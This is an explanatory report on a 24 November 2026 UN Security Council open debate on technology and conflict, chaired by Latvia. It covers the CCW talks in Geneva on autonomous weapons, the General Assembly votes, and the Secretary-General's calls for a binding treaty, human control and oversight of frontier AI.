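# Member state positions at the UN Security Council debate on technology and conflict, 24 November 2026

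## What was the debate of 24 November 2026, and who convened it?

Latvia convened the UN Security Council's high-level open debate "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change" on Tuesday, 24 November 2026. It held the Council's presidency that month for the first time, and Latvian President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the debate, as the Chancery of the President of Latvia announced in *Valsts prezidents vada ANO Drošības padomes augsta līmeņa atklātās debates* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the meeting.

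The debate covered more than weapons. allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026), a version of UN News's live page on the debate, describes the Council considering AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation, as well as how new tools could help with early warning, mediation and peacekeeping. A later version, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), notes that the Council called technology a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping in 2021, and that a review of UN peace operations by Guterres in July 2026 made closing the technology gap a priority. A delegate could therefore speak only about peacekeepers' equipment or disinformation and stay on topic, so a speech that does not mention autonomous weapons is not evidence of a state's position on them either way.

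### The Council, its members and its open debates

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force, and the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a substantive resolution. The General Assembly, where all UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year.

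In November 2026 the elected members were Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, whose terms end in December, and Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia, which joined in January. *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists the last five as incoming members. Latvia first submitted its candidacy in 2011 and won 178 of the 188 votes cast in 2025, according to *"Time of empires is over," says Latvia* (2026), an article on Baltic Takes, a news site about the Baltic states.

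The Council presidency rotates monthly in English alphabetical order, so Greece held it in October 2026 and Latvia in November, with Liberia next. Because each of the 15 members presides for a month, Latvia will not preside again before its term ends in December 2027, which made November 2026 its only chance this term to set a theme as president.

An open debate is a public meeting at which UN members outside the Council may speak but not vote. "High-level" signals that the presidency hopes ministers or heads of state will attend, not only ambassadors. Latvia's foreign minister spoke at an open debate on AI and international security that the Republic of Korea convened in September 2025, more than three months before Latvia took its Council seat (Braže, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Minister of Foreign Affairs of Latvia, Baiba Braže*).

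The presidency controls much of the staging of such a meeting. Latvia's Foreign Ministry writes in *Latvia begins it's term at the UN Security Council* that the member in the chair "promotes its priority issues". That member picks the theme and title, decides who from its own government will preside, and circulates a concept note, which sets out the theme and the questions for speakers. Sierra Leone followed the usual pattern during its presidency in November 2025. It chose two "signature events" (Security Council Report, *What's In Blue*, 2025) and planned for its president, Julius Maada Bio, to chair both (Security Council Report, *November 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). The choice of chair can be even freer. The United States opened its March 2026 presidency with the First Lady, Melania Trump, presiding over a meeting on children, technology and education in conflict, and Latvia's ambassador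 to the UN congratulated Washington on it (Pavļuta-Deslandes, *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, Permanent Representative of Latvia*, 2026).

As president, Latvia could bring military technology before the Council and word the invitation, but it could not make anyone agree to anything. The members together adopt the month's programme of work, and a presidential statement, the formal text that a president issues on the Council's behalf, needs the consent of all 15.

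### Why Latvia chose technology

Technology was already among Latvia's priorities when it joined the Council. Its foreign ministry's priorities for the two-year term put Russia's war against Ukraine first, gender equality and the protection of women in conflict second, and what the ministry called the latest security challenges third: hybrid threats, cyberattacks, disinformation and security risks from AI. By the time of Latvia's presidency, technology had moved up. The headline of the ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026) names two priorities for November, Ukraine and "the challenges and opportunities of new technologies".

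Foreign minister Baiba Braže gave the reasons for the debate at the start of the month. Baltic Takes reported her argument that AI, unmanned systems and robotics are changing security quickly and directly making wars more violent. She said that "existing international organisations cannot keep up" and need rapid modernisation, and that the Security Council, the General Assembly and other forums should all take up the matter.

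This is a case for discussing technology at the UN. It does not commit Latvia to any particular rule, and a government could accept all of it while either opposing or demanding a treaty on autonomous weapons. The source for Latvia's own position is the national statement Rinkēvičs delivered at the debate.

The two November priorities are also more closely related than the headline suggests. In *Latvia Sheds Its Quiet Ways* (2026), an interview with PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, Ambassador Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes explains Latvia's priorities by pointing to its struggle for independence, which it regained in 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed, and to the keen sense of sovereignty and territorial integrity that resulted. Given this history and its border with Russia, Latvia has reason to think that drones and disinformation may be used against it. In an earlier speech, in September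 2025, Braže was more even in tone, saying that AI offered "vast opportunities" for growth, science and health care but also posed serious challenges to peace and security.

Latvia was also building on others' earlier work. After Korea's debate in 2025, Greece used its Council presidency to hold an open debate on emerging technologies and maritime security on 29 October 2026, where the Latvian ambassador thanked Greece for organising it (Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026), *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*). Greece and Latvia had also set up an informal Council expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November.

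### The concept note and the formal details

The live page links a UN document, number N2628827, which appears to be Latvia's concept note. UN News drew from it the claim that AI and other new technologies now spread around the world within months, where earlier ones took decades. If that is right, it supports Braže's complaint about slow institutions, since a treaty usually takes years to negotiate and more years to enter into force. The questions that the note put to speakers remain unconfirmed. (N2628827 is a processing number. Papers of this kind normally circulate as an annex to an ambassador's letter and carry a second number beginning with S and the year, which is the one to look for in a UN library.)

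The meeting number, the number of speakers and the names of any briefers besides Guterres are also unconfirmed. Latvia's debate very probably came under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", the standing heading the Council uses for most of its thematic debates, including Korea's on AI and Greece's on maritime security.

A meeting on a scientific theme that Switzerland convened as Council president in October 2024 gives an idea of how such a meeting opens. According to the verbatim record (UN Security Council, 2024), the president first invited four briefers, including the director of the UN's disarmament research institute and two scientists from Lausanne. The invitation was made under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which lets the Council hear people who represent no member state. The president then drew members' attention to the Swiss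 concept paper and gave the floor to the briefers.

### Military AI, autonomous weapons, human control and binding rules

Speakers at the UN often conflate these four terms, and much of the disagreement between states concerns the differences between them.

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to target selection. Most of it does not fire weapons. Some programs predict when a truck engine will fail, for example, and others translate intercepted radio traffic.

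Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are a much smaller class. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. Campaigners call them killer robots, and so did Guterres at the debate.

Suppose an army is hunting for mobile rocket launchers behind a front line. Software searches hours of drone video, marks a vehicle under some trees as a probable launcher and sends its coordinates to an officer. The officer looks at the image, checks what else is nearby and decides whether to order a strike. The software may have heavily influenced that decision, but a person made it, so any missile fired is not an autonomous weapon. Now suppose the army loads the same recognition software into an armed drone and sends it to patrol a strip of forest for two hours and dive on any launcher it detects. Nobody picks the vehicle, so if the software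 mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, no one can notice before the drone hits it. Weapons of this second sort have existed since the last century, when Israel developed the Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then flies into the source.

The two cases can use identical recognition code, so an inspector looking only at the software could not tell them apart. The distinction is also unclear in practice. An officer who has ten seconds for each of a hundred recommendations formally makes the decisions but may do little more than press a button.

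Human control, the requirement that people keep the decision to use force, is easy to support in general terms. Two delegates who both endorse it can still disagree about how much control is needed and at what stage, and therefore about whether the patrolling drone is allowed. On a strict reading, a person must approve each attack, which rules out the drone. On a looser reading, the drone is allowed because a commander chose the area, the two-hour limit and the type of target before launch.

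Binding rules are treaties or protocols that create legal duties for the states that join them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, already has several such protocols, including one from 1995 that prohibits blinding laser weapons. A government that breaks a political declaration or voluntary norm may be embarrassed, but it has broken no law. The existing laws of war apply to armies whatever weapons they use, so the argument is over whether autonomous weapons need additional law. The week before the debate, a push in Geneva by around 100 countries to negotiate a binding instrument "fell short", according to UN News.

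The distinction between military AI and autonomous weapons affects what a treaty would do. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, says Guterres warned that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting and repeated a call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would ban or restrict the patrolling drone but leave the officer's screen unchanged.

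### The record of the debate

The fullest record is the webcast, which UN Web TV carried live. The official record is the verbatim record, a printed transcript of every speech, with those in other languages translated into English. The UN labels these records S/PV followed by the meeting number. It also publishes transcripts online, and its press office normally issues a speaker-by-speaker summary. A search found no press summary of this debate, and no UN transcript or verbatim record has been located.

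The remaining sources are governments' own published texts and news reports. Latvia published its full statement on the president's website, as Rinkēvičs (2026), *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā*. A government's own text is good evidence of what it wanted to say, but speakers sometimes cut or add a passage at the podium, and only the webcast or the verbatim record can show whether they did. News reports give less detail. Xinhua's article covers Guterres's speech, and a reporter with only a few hundred words will leave out most of what most delegations said. If a state has published nothing and no reporter quoted its delegate on autonomous weapons, its position at this debate is unknown.

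## What did the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons decide the week before?

Early on Saturday, 21 November 2026, three days before the Council debate, states at the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW in Geneva agreed to spend two more years writing a document on autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they put off deciding whether the document would be binding. The conference had opened on 16 November. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, as the Associated Press noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

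### The convention, its consensus rule and its expert group

The CCW is a 1980 framework convention with a separate protocol for each category of weapon it restricts. It has five protocols so far, the newest from 2003, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Magnus Løvold covers the talks closely in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

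The convention has 128 parties, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026), but a protocol binds only the countries that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed account of the conference and its final document by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

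CCW parties decide by consensus, so each of them effectively has a veto, which only five states have on the Security Council. A single objection can even stop a meeting from adopting its agenda. In an article quoted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW was once an aspiration and has become "a requirement without which action is impossible". The rule also helps to explain why the main military powers attend, since they risk little in talks where nobody can outvote them.

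CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). They have changed the wording of its instructions gradually. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, so the elements could end up in a treaty or a voluntary code.

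From 2024, the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted and revised a "rolling text" of these elements. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The September report follows the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system and adds an explicit exclusion for cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike it.

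Many states want to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, calls this the "two-tier approach" and considers it common ground among states. In October, Norway asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a mandate covering both "prohibitions and regulations".

Supporters disagree about which weapons to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for much the same just before the conference. A narrower ban would cover only weapons that no army could use lawfully. Critics can object that the laws of war already forbid using those weapons, while defenders can answer that a treaty would settle which weapons they are.

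The regulated weapons would remain legal, with limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate. The drone sent to hunt rocket launchers could plausibly be one of these, provided its users can predict what it will do. If its operators reprogrammed it to hunt soldiers, the ICRC's rules would ban it.

The experts agreed on much of how to regulate autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, the September elements call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on an operation's scale, duration and area, and a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They also call for safeguards against biased data and against operators trusting a machine too readily, and they state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the ICRC complained that the experts could not agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and mostly restated general principles of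 law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make the final text.

Some of the disputed wording concerned human control. ThePrint reported that in March 2026 the rolling text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Treaty supporters often prefer "meaningful human control", the phrase Nigeria's defence minister used in September. "Context appropriate" leaves more room for the looser reading of human control, while "meaningful" suggests a minimum that every attack must meet, without defining it.

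Human Rights Watch (2026) objected to another phrase, which presented safeguards, such as weapons reviews, as steps to take "in addition to their legal obligations". A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review new weapons, and Human Rights Watch feared that the phrase would give these safeguards less weight than the rest of the text.

### The proposals before the conference

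The main text under discussion came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee. On 23 October he circulated a draft mandate for negotiating a protocol, with a draft protocol due in 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already asked for a draft in 2027. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations, without another round of discussion first. Panama was the only one of the seven then on the Security Council.

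The United States proposed a non-binding document in a working paper dated 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

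| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | A document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

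Many countries supported a treaty, but the number depends on what is counted. UN News reported that around 100 countries were pushing for a binding instrument in Geneva. Automated Decision Research, which tracks state positions, counted more than 70 that accepted the experts' elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 behind a joint statement a year earlier. Its broadest count included 130 states that had at some point signalled support for a treaty. A government can support a treaty in principle but object to the draft or the forum.

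### How the push fell short

Russia's first objection was to observers' speaking rights. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 13 November, at one of two smaller CCW meetings held just before the conference, a Russian representative accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion". Russia wanted to confine all observers to one slot at the end of the day, and to close it if any party complained that a speaker had become political.

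Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members said it would undercut the conference president, and the United States, Panama and the United Kingdom also objected. Both smaller meetings ended without an agenda. In 2024, the CCW's annual meeting had gone ahead only informally after a similar Russian objection (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

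The same thing happened at the Review Conference, where Russia blocked the agenda on Monday and delegates spent the week in informal session. Pakistan said on Tuesday that the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the fullest account of the closed-door talks that followed.

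By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates also disagreed about whether the new text should create rules or mainly "clarify" and "codify" existing law. On Friday afternoon, a compromise text called for a "framework protocol", but by Løvold's account nobody seemed able to explain the term.

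Treaty supporters then made concessions through the night. "Protocol" was replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At around two in the morning, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed states to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase had been removed.

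Løvold's account calls for some caution because his employer wants a treaty and part of it comes from corridor talk, including a report that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia, in comments to Deen for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (Euronews, 2026) also named Russia on the Friday.

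The United States' working paper openly opposed a binding text. Løvold holds the country jointly responsible for weakening the draft during the week, but he attributes the objections in the final hours to Russia alone. None of these accounts covers what China did in the closed sessions, so they don't show whether it supported or opposed the draft there.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group will also consider whether those laws need to be codified or developed. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will report by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party could block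 that recommendation. The parties would also need consensus to act on it.

The group's first sessions are due on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The conference also endorsed the September elements, which gives the group an agreed starting point, but it achieved little else. 日本時事新聞 reports that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference. The final document does not name the states that objected.

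Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The older mandates support both readings. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", so on that point the parties ended up where they were five years earlier. But what the group is meant to elaborate has changed from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" and now to an instrument itself, and the group is supposed to produce a complete text by 2028. In practice, elaborating a text line by line may look much like negotiating one. Under this wording, Russia has not agreed that treaty negotiations have begun, and treaty supporters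 have no assurance that they ever will.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so one state cannot block a resolution. Its First Committee handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The committee votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on them in December.

On 29 October 2026 the committee adopted a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

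In November 2025 the committee had adopted that year's resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the same five states voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and Burundi joined the five in voting against. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject had passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

The 2026 resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", without the words "legally binding". A government that prefers voluntary guidelines could therefore vote for it, so the 163 votes in favour can't all be counted as support for a treaty. The vote does show that few states were willing to oppose negotiations openly. The resolution had no legal force in Geneva, where three weeks later a single objection was enough to remove the word "negotiate".

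### Negotiating outside the CCW

Treaty supporters can negotiate outside the CCW. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines stopped waiting for consensus there and negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Convention separately. Norway launched a similar process in Oslo that led to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The General Assembly can also open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

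In a process outside the CCW, no single state could block the result. Participants could restore the prohibitions dropped in Geneva, and could set a deadline and keep to it. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process", saying she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restrictions within the CCW. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention.

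However, the main military powers may not join such a treaty, which would leave its members bound by limits that their most likely opponents had refused. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Several European states, including Latvia, have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons need the participation of all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology.

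The objection is weaker than it appears, because a CCW protocol would not bind Russia or the United States either unless they chose to join it. Staying in the CCW keeps them in the negotiations, where they might accept something, but it also lets them decide what everyone else may negotiate there. The value of a treaty without them largely depends on whether it would change how they behave. Supporters can hope that it would stigmatise the weapons and put pressure on manufacturers and allies. Those effects are harder to achieve with software that an army can add to an ordinary drone than with landmines, which inspectors can see, count and destroy.

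Campaigners have called for a process outside the CCW before, including Amnesty International UK after an earlier round of failed talks. When the Sixth Review Conference failed in 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using consensus to hold the majority "hostage". Five years later the main talks were still in the CCW. Løvold now thinks serious states will have to go elsewhere. Rauf expects them to look first at what the experts produce in 2027 and 2028, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until then.

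## What did the Secretary-General ask for?

António Guterres asked states to urgently start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons and to keep humans in control of killing and of nuclear weapons. He also asked for international oversight of the most capable AI systems and for accountability from the companies that build them. He had made the weapons requests several times before and had little time left to press them, since his second term ends on 31 December 2026. A search found no official text of the speech. Xinhua published the fullest account, though other news agencies reported passages it left out.

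Guterres also told the Council that AI could help the UN's peacekeeping and political missions, according to *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. But he said that more information did not always mean better decisions, and that technology could not replace the relationships and trust that peacemaking depends on.

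### AI on the battlefield

Guterres named three risks that unregulated AI poses to peace and security, starting with its use in war. He said AI was increasing autonomy across military functions and cited reports that algorithms increasingly shape life-and-death decisions, from intelligence gathering to target selection. The news accounts mention no particular war, army or product. Mistakes at one stage can carry into the next. If one program wrongly links a phone to a militia, a second may list the phone's owner as a target, and the officer who approves the strike may see only the second program's recommendation.

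The Secretary-General's harshest words were for autonomous weapons. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he told the Council, as Global Issues reported. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he called machines that select targets and take lives without human control morally repugnant and politically unacceptable. *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that he had also used the phrase "morally repugnant" in July. His condemnation leaves open what counts as human control, so a government that reads the term loosely could applaud the speech and still deploy a drone that patrols a forest for rocket launchers.

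Guterres warned that armed groups can obtain these capabilities too, and that AI can increase dangers in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences. Armed groups can get the technology partly because much of it is civilian. A militia can buy small drones in a shop and download image-recognition software. In July Guterres had spoken about powerful AI chips designed for civilian use moving to the battlefield, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). A treaty on autonomous weapons would not directly solve this, because armed groups cannot join it, but it could oblige its members to stop people on their territory from supplying such groups.

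The Secretary-General called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communications a recipe for catastrophe. These systems include the sensors that warn of an attack, the command posts where leaders decide how to respond, and the networks that connect them. Leaders may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, a judgment that a more automated system might not have left to a person.

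Guterres also said that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". After a strike on the wrong building, a commander could blame the software, and its developer could blame how the army used it. The laws of war hold people and states responsible, so blaming a program is not in itself a defence. An investigator may still find it hard to establish what the commander knew and whether he or she had time to question the software's recommendation.

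### Disinformation and the AI race

The second risk was disinformation. Guterres argued that parties cannot agree on peace if they cannot agree on what is real, and that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation and undermined trust in institutions. In *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, an article for Syria's state news agency, Deeb (2026) adds that Guterres drew attention to attacks meant to silence women politicians, peacebuilders and leaders. Disinformation could also undo the Council's work if, for instance, a fabricated video of soldiers shooting prisoners ended a ceasefire before monitors reached the site of the supposed killings.

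Guterres wanted technology companies to detect campaigns that spread falsehoods and incite violence, and people on the ground to meet face to face to calm tensions and rebuild trust. Peacekeepers and mediators already do the face-to-face work, but detecting the campaigns depends on companies that the UN does not control.

The third risk he named was an uncontrolled AI race, driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. AI needs energy, water, minerals and industrial capacity, and he said data centres' consumption and the rush for critical minerals were already inflaming tensions within and between countries.

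He was also worried that a handful of countries and companies hold most of the power. He said that most states, including many developing countries, have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that this concentration shapes political processes, feeds the commercialisation of war and deepens inequality. In September, he had made a broader version of the argument to the General Assembly, saying that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine the balance of power, as territory, industry and finance once did (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). He told the Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. That applies above all to the United States and China, both of which can veto any action the Council might take.

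### The requests and what they would require

**Negotiations on autonomous weapons.** Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument days after the Geneva conference had failed to start them. For negotiations to begin, the parties to the CCW would have to replace their new mandate by consensus, or willing states would have to negotiate elsewhere. At the Council's AI debate in September 2025, he had asked for a binding instrument by 2026, according to a UN press release. The accounts of his 2026 speech give no new deadline.

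Reports differ on what he wanted the treaty to do. Deeb writes that it should "prohibit" lethal autonomous weapons systems, while Xinhua reports only that he wanted an instrument "on" them. UN News reported that his message to the Geneva conference asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which fits the common proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

Guterres's request for **human control over decisions to kill** is wider than the treaty because he applied it to the use of force in general, so it also covers an officer who approves targets on a screen. An army could act on it immediately by giving that officer enough time, information and authority to reject a recommendation. Other states would struggle to check this, because careful and hurried reviews can leave the same approval in the records.

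Guterres said that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, only people may decide to use them. This rule covers only the decision itself, so a nuclear-armed state could commit to it and still let AI analyse the satellite data its leader relies on. Guterres also warned about integrating AI with nuclear command, which suggests that he would worry about that use too.

**Common baselines and evaluations for frontier AI.** Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Without a common method, two companies might test differently whether a new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. One might give the model a written exam, while the other watches volunteers use it in a laboratory. Both may report that the risk is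 low, but nobody could compare their results. With a common method they would run the same test, and with a common baseline they would have to add the same protections once a model passed a certain score. Verification is the demanding part, because it implies that someone outside the company checks the result. Governments would have to secure access to models that companies treat as trade secrets and that armies may also use.

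**A multilateral framework with independent oversight.** Guterres wanted states to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, backed by "credible and independent oversight". The reports don't say whether he meant a treaty, a new agency or something looser. Even a voluntary framework would require governments to let an outside body judge systems they regard as strategic assets. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious precedent, but its inspectors look for nuclear material, which is scarce and leaves physical traces, whereas anyone with the right files can copy an AI model.

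**Accountability for companies.** Guterres argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that the same standard must apply to AI. This would mostly require national laws, since treaties generally bind states rather than companies. In aviation, regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. AI developers could face similar duties to test systems before release and report accidents. Engineers can predict fairly well how a wing will behave under load, but the science of predicting what an AI model will do is much younger, so certification would provide less assurance for AI than for aircraft. Accident reports could still be worth requiring, since they helped make flying safe.

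Anadolu Ajansı also reported that he called for confidence-building measures on the risks of technology. These are modest steps that reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, such as hotlines between armed forces or advance notice of exercises. They do not require a treaty, and rivals with very little trust in each other have often agreed on them.

### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

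Guterres's requests about frontier AI relied on two new UN bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum where all states discuss AI rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who report on AI's capabilities and risks. Guterres told the Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice, that the Panel gives them all the same evidence, and that "we must use them to build effective cooperation."

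The General Assembly created both the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity. Much like the UN's climate panel, it summarises existing research without prescribing policy. It presents its annual report to the Dialogue, where governments and others compare their approaches. Neither body can make rules, so if the Dialogue agreed on a baseline for frontier AI, governments would still have to write it into their own laws or a treaty.

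The Assembly also restricted both bodies to the non-military domain. They are well suited to discussing how to evaluate a commercial model, but they have no mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, although Guterres spoke about killer robots when he opened the Dialogue. The restriction is in tension with his point that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring. For example, the Panel could assess how reliably a model recognises vehicles in photographs, but it has no mandate to study how an army might use the same model to find targets.

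### What the Council could do itself

Guterres told members that they had a "special duty" to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace and security. The Council has more power to act on this than it usually uses. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, resolution 1373 required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and in 2004 resolution 1540 required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from armed groups. The Council could impose a similar duty for AI-enabled weapons, which would address his concern about armed groups faster than a treaty could. It could also extend arms embargoes to particular drones or software, and tell peacekeeping missions how to use new technology or respond to disinformation.

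The Security Council is also well placed to endorse human control over nuclear weapons. Six of the nine states with such weapons had seats in November 2026: the five permanent members and Pakistan. A presidential statement would not legally bind them, but all six would have had to accept it.

The Council can find it hard to agree even on a statement. In September 2026 it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and Global Issues reported tense talks beforehand over the references to specific groups and the wording on new technology. The permanent members have often been able to agree on terrorism, but Russia and the United States had just opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva, and either could veto a resolution.

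The UN Charter also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but the Council has never produced one, and states have negotiated their arms treaties elsewhere. The General Assembly could open such talks by majority vote. It has already addressed military AI more broadly in a resolution of December 2024, which Guterres cited to the Council in September 2025, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Making rules for companies remains mainly a task for national parliaments.

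Guterres had made similar requests before. In December 2024 he told the Council that every moment of delay in establishing international guardrails "increases the risk for us all", according to Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

### The Red Cross president's statement

Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, also addressed the debate, probably as an invited briefer. A search found no list of briefers, so there may have been others. According to the full heading of her published statement, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), no weapon, technology or method of war should put fighting beyond human control.

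According to Deeb's article, Spoljaric warned that the world was approaching a point where human lives could increasingly depend on decisions made by machines. She said governments must set and enforce limits on the use of technology in war, because the technology itself imposes none. She wanted them to act immediately, because a delay could let these capabilities spread and become harder to control. On 24 August, she and Guterres had jointly appealed for new rules (ICRC 2026).

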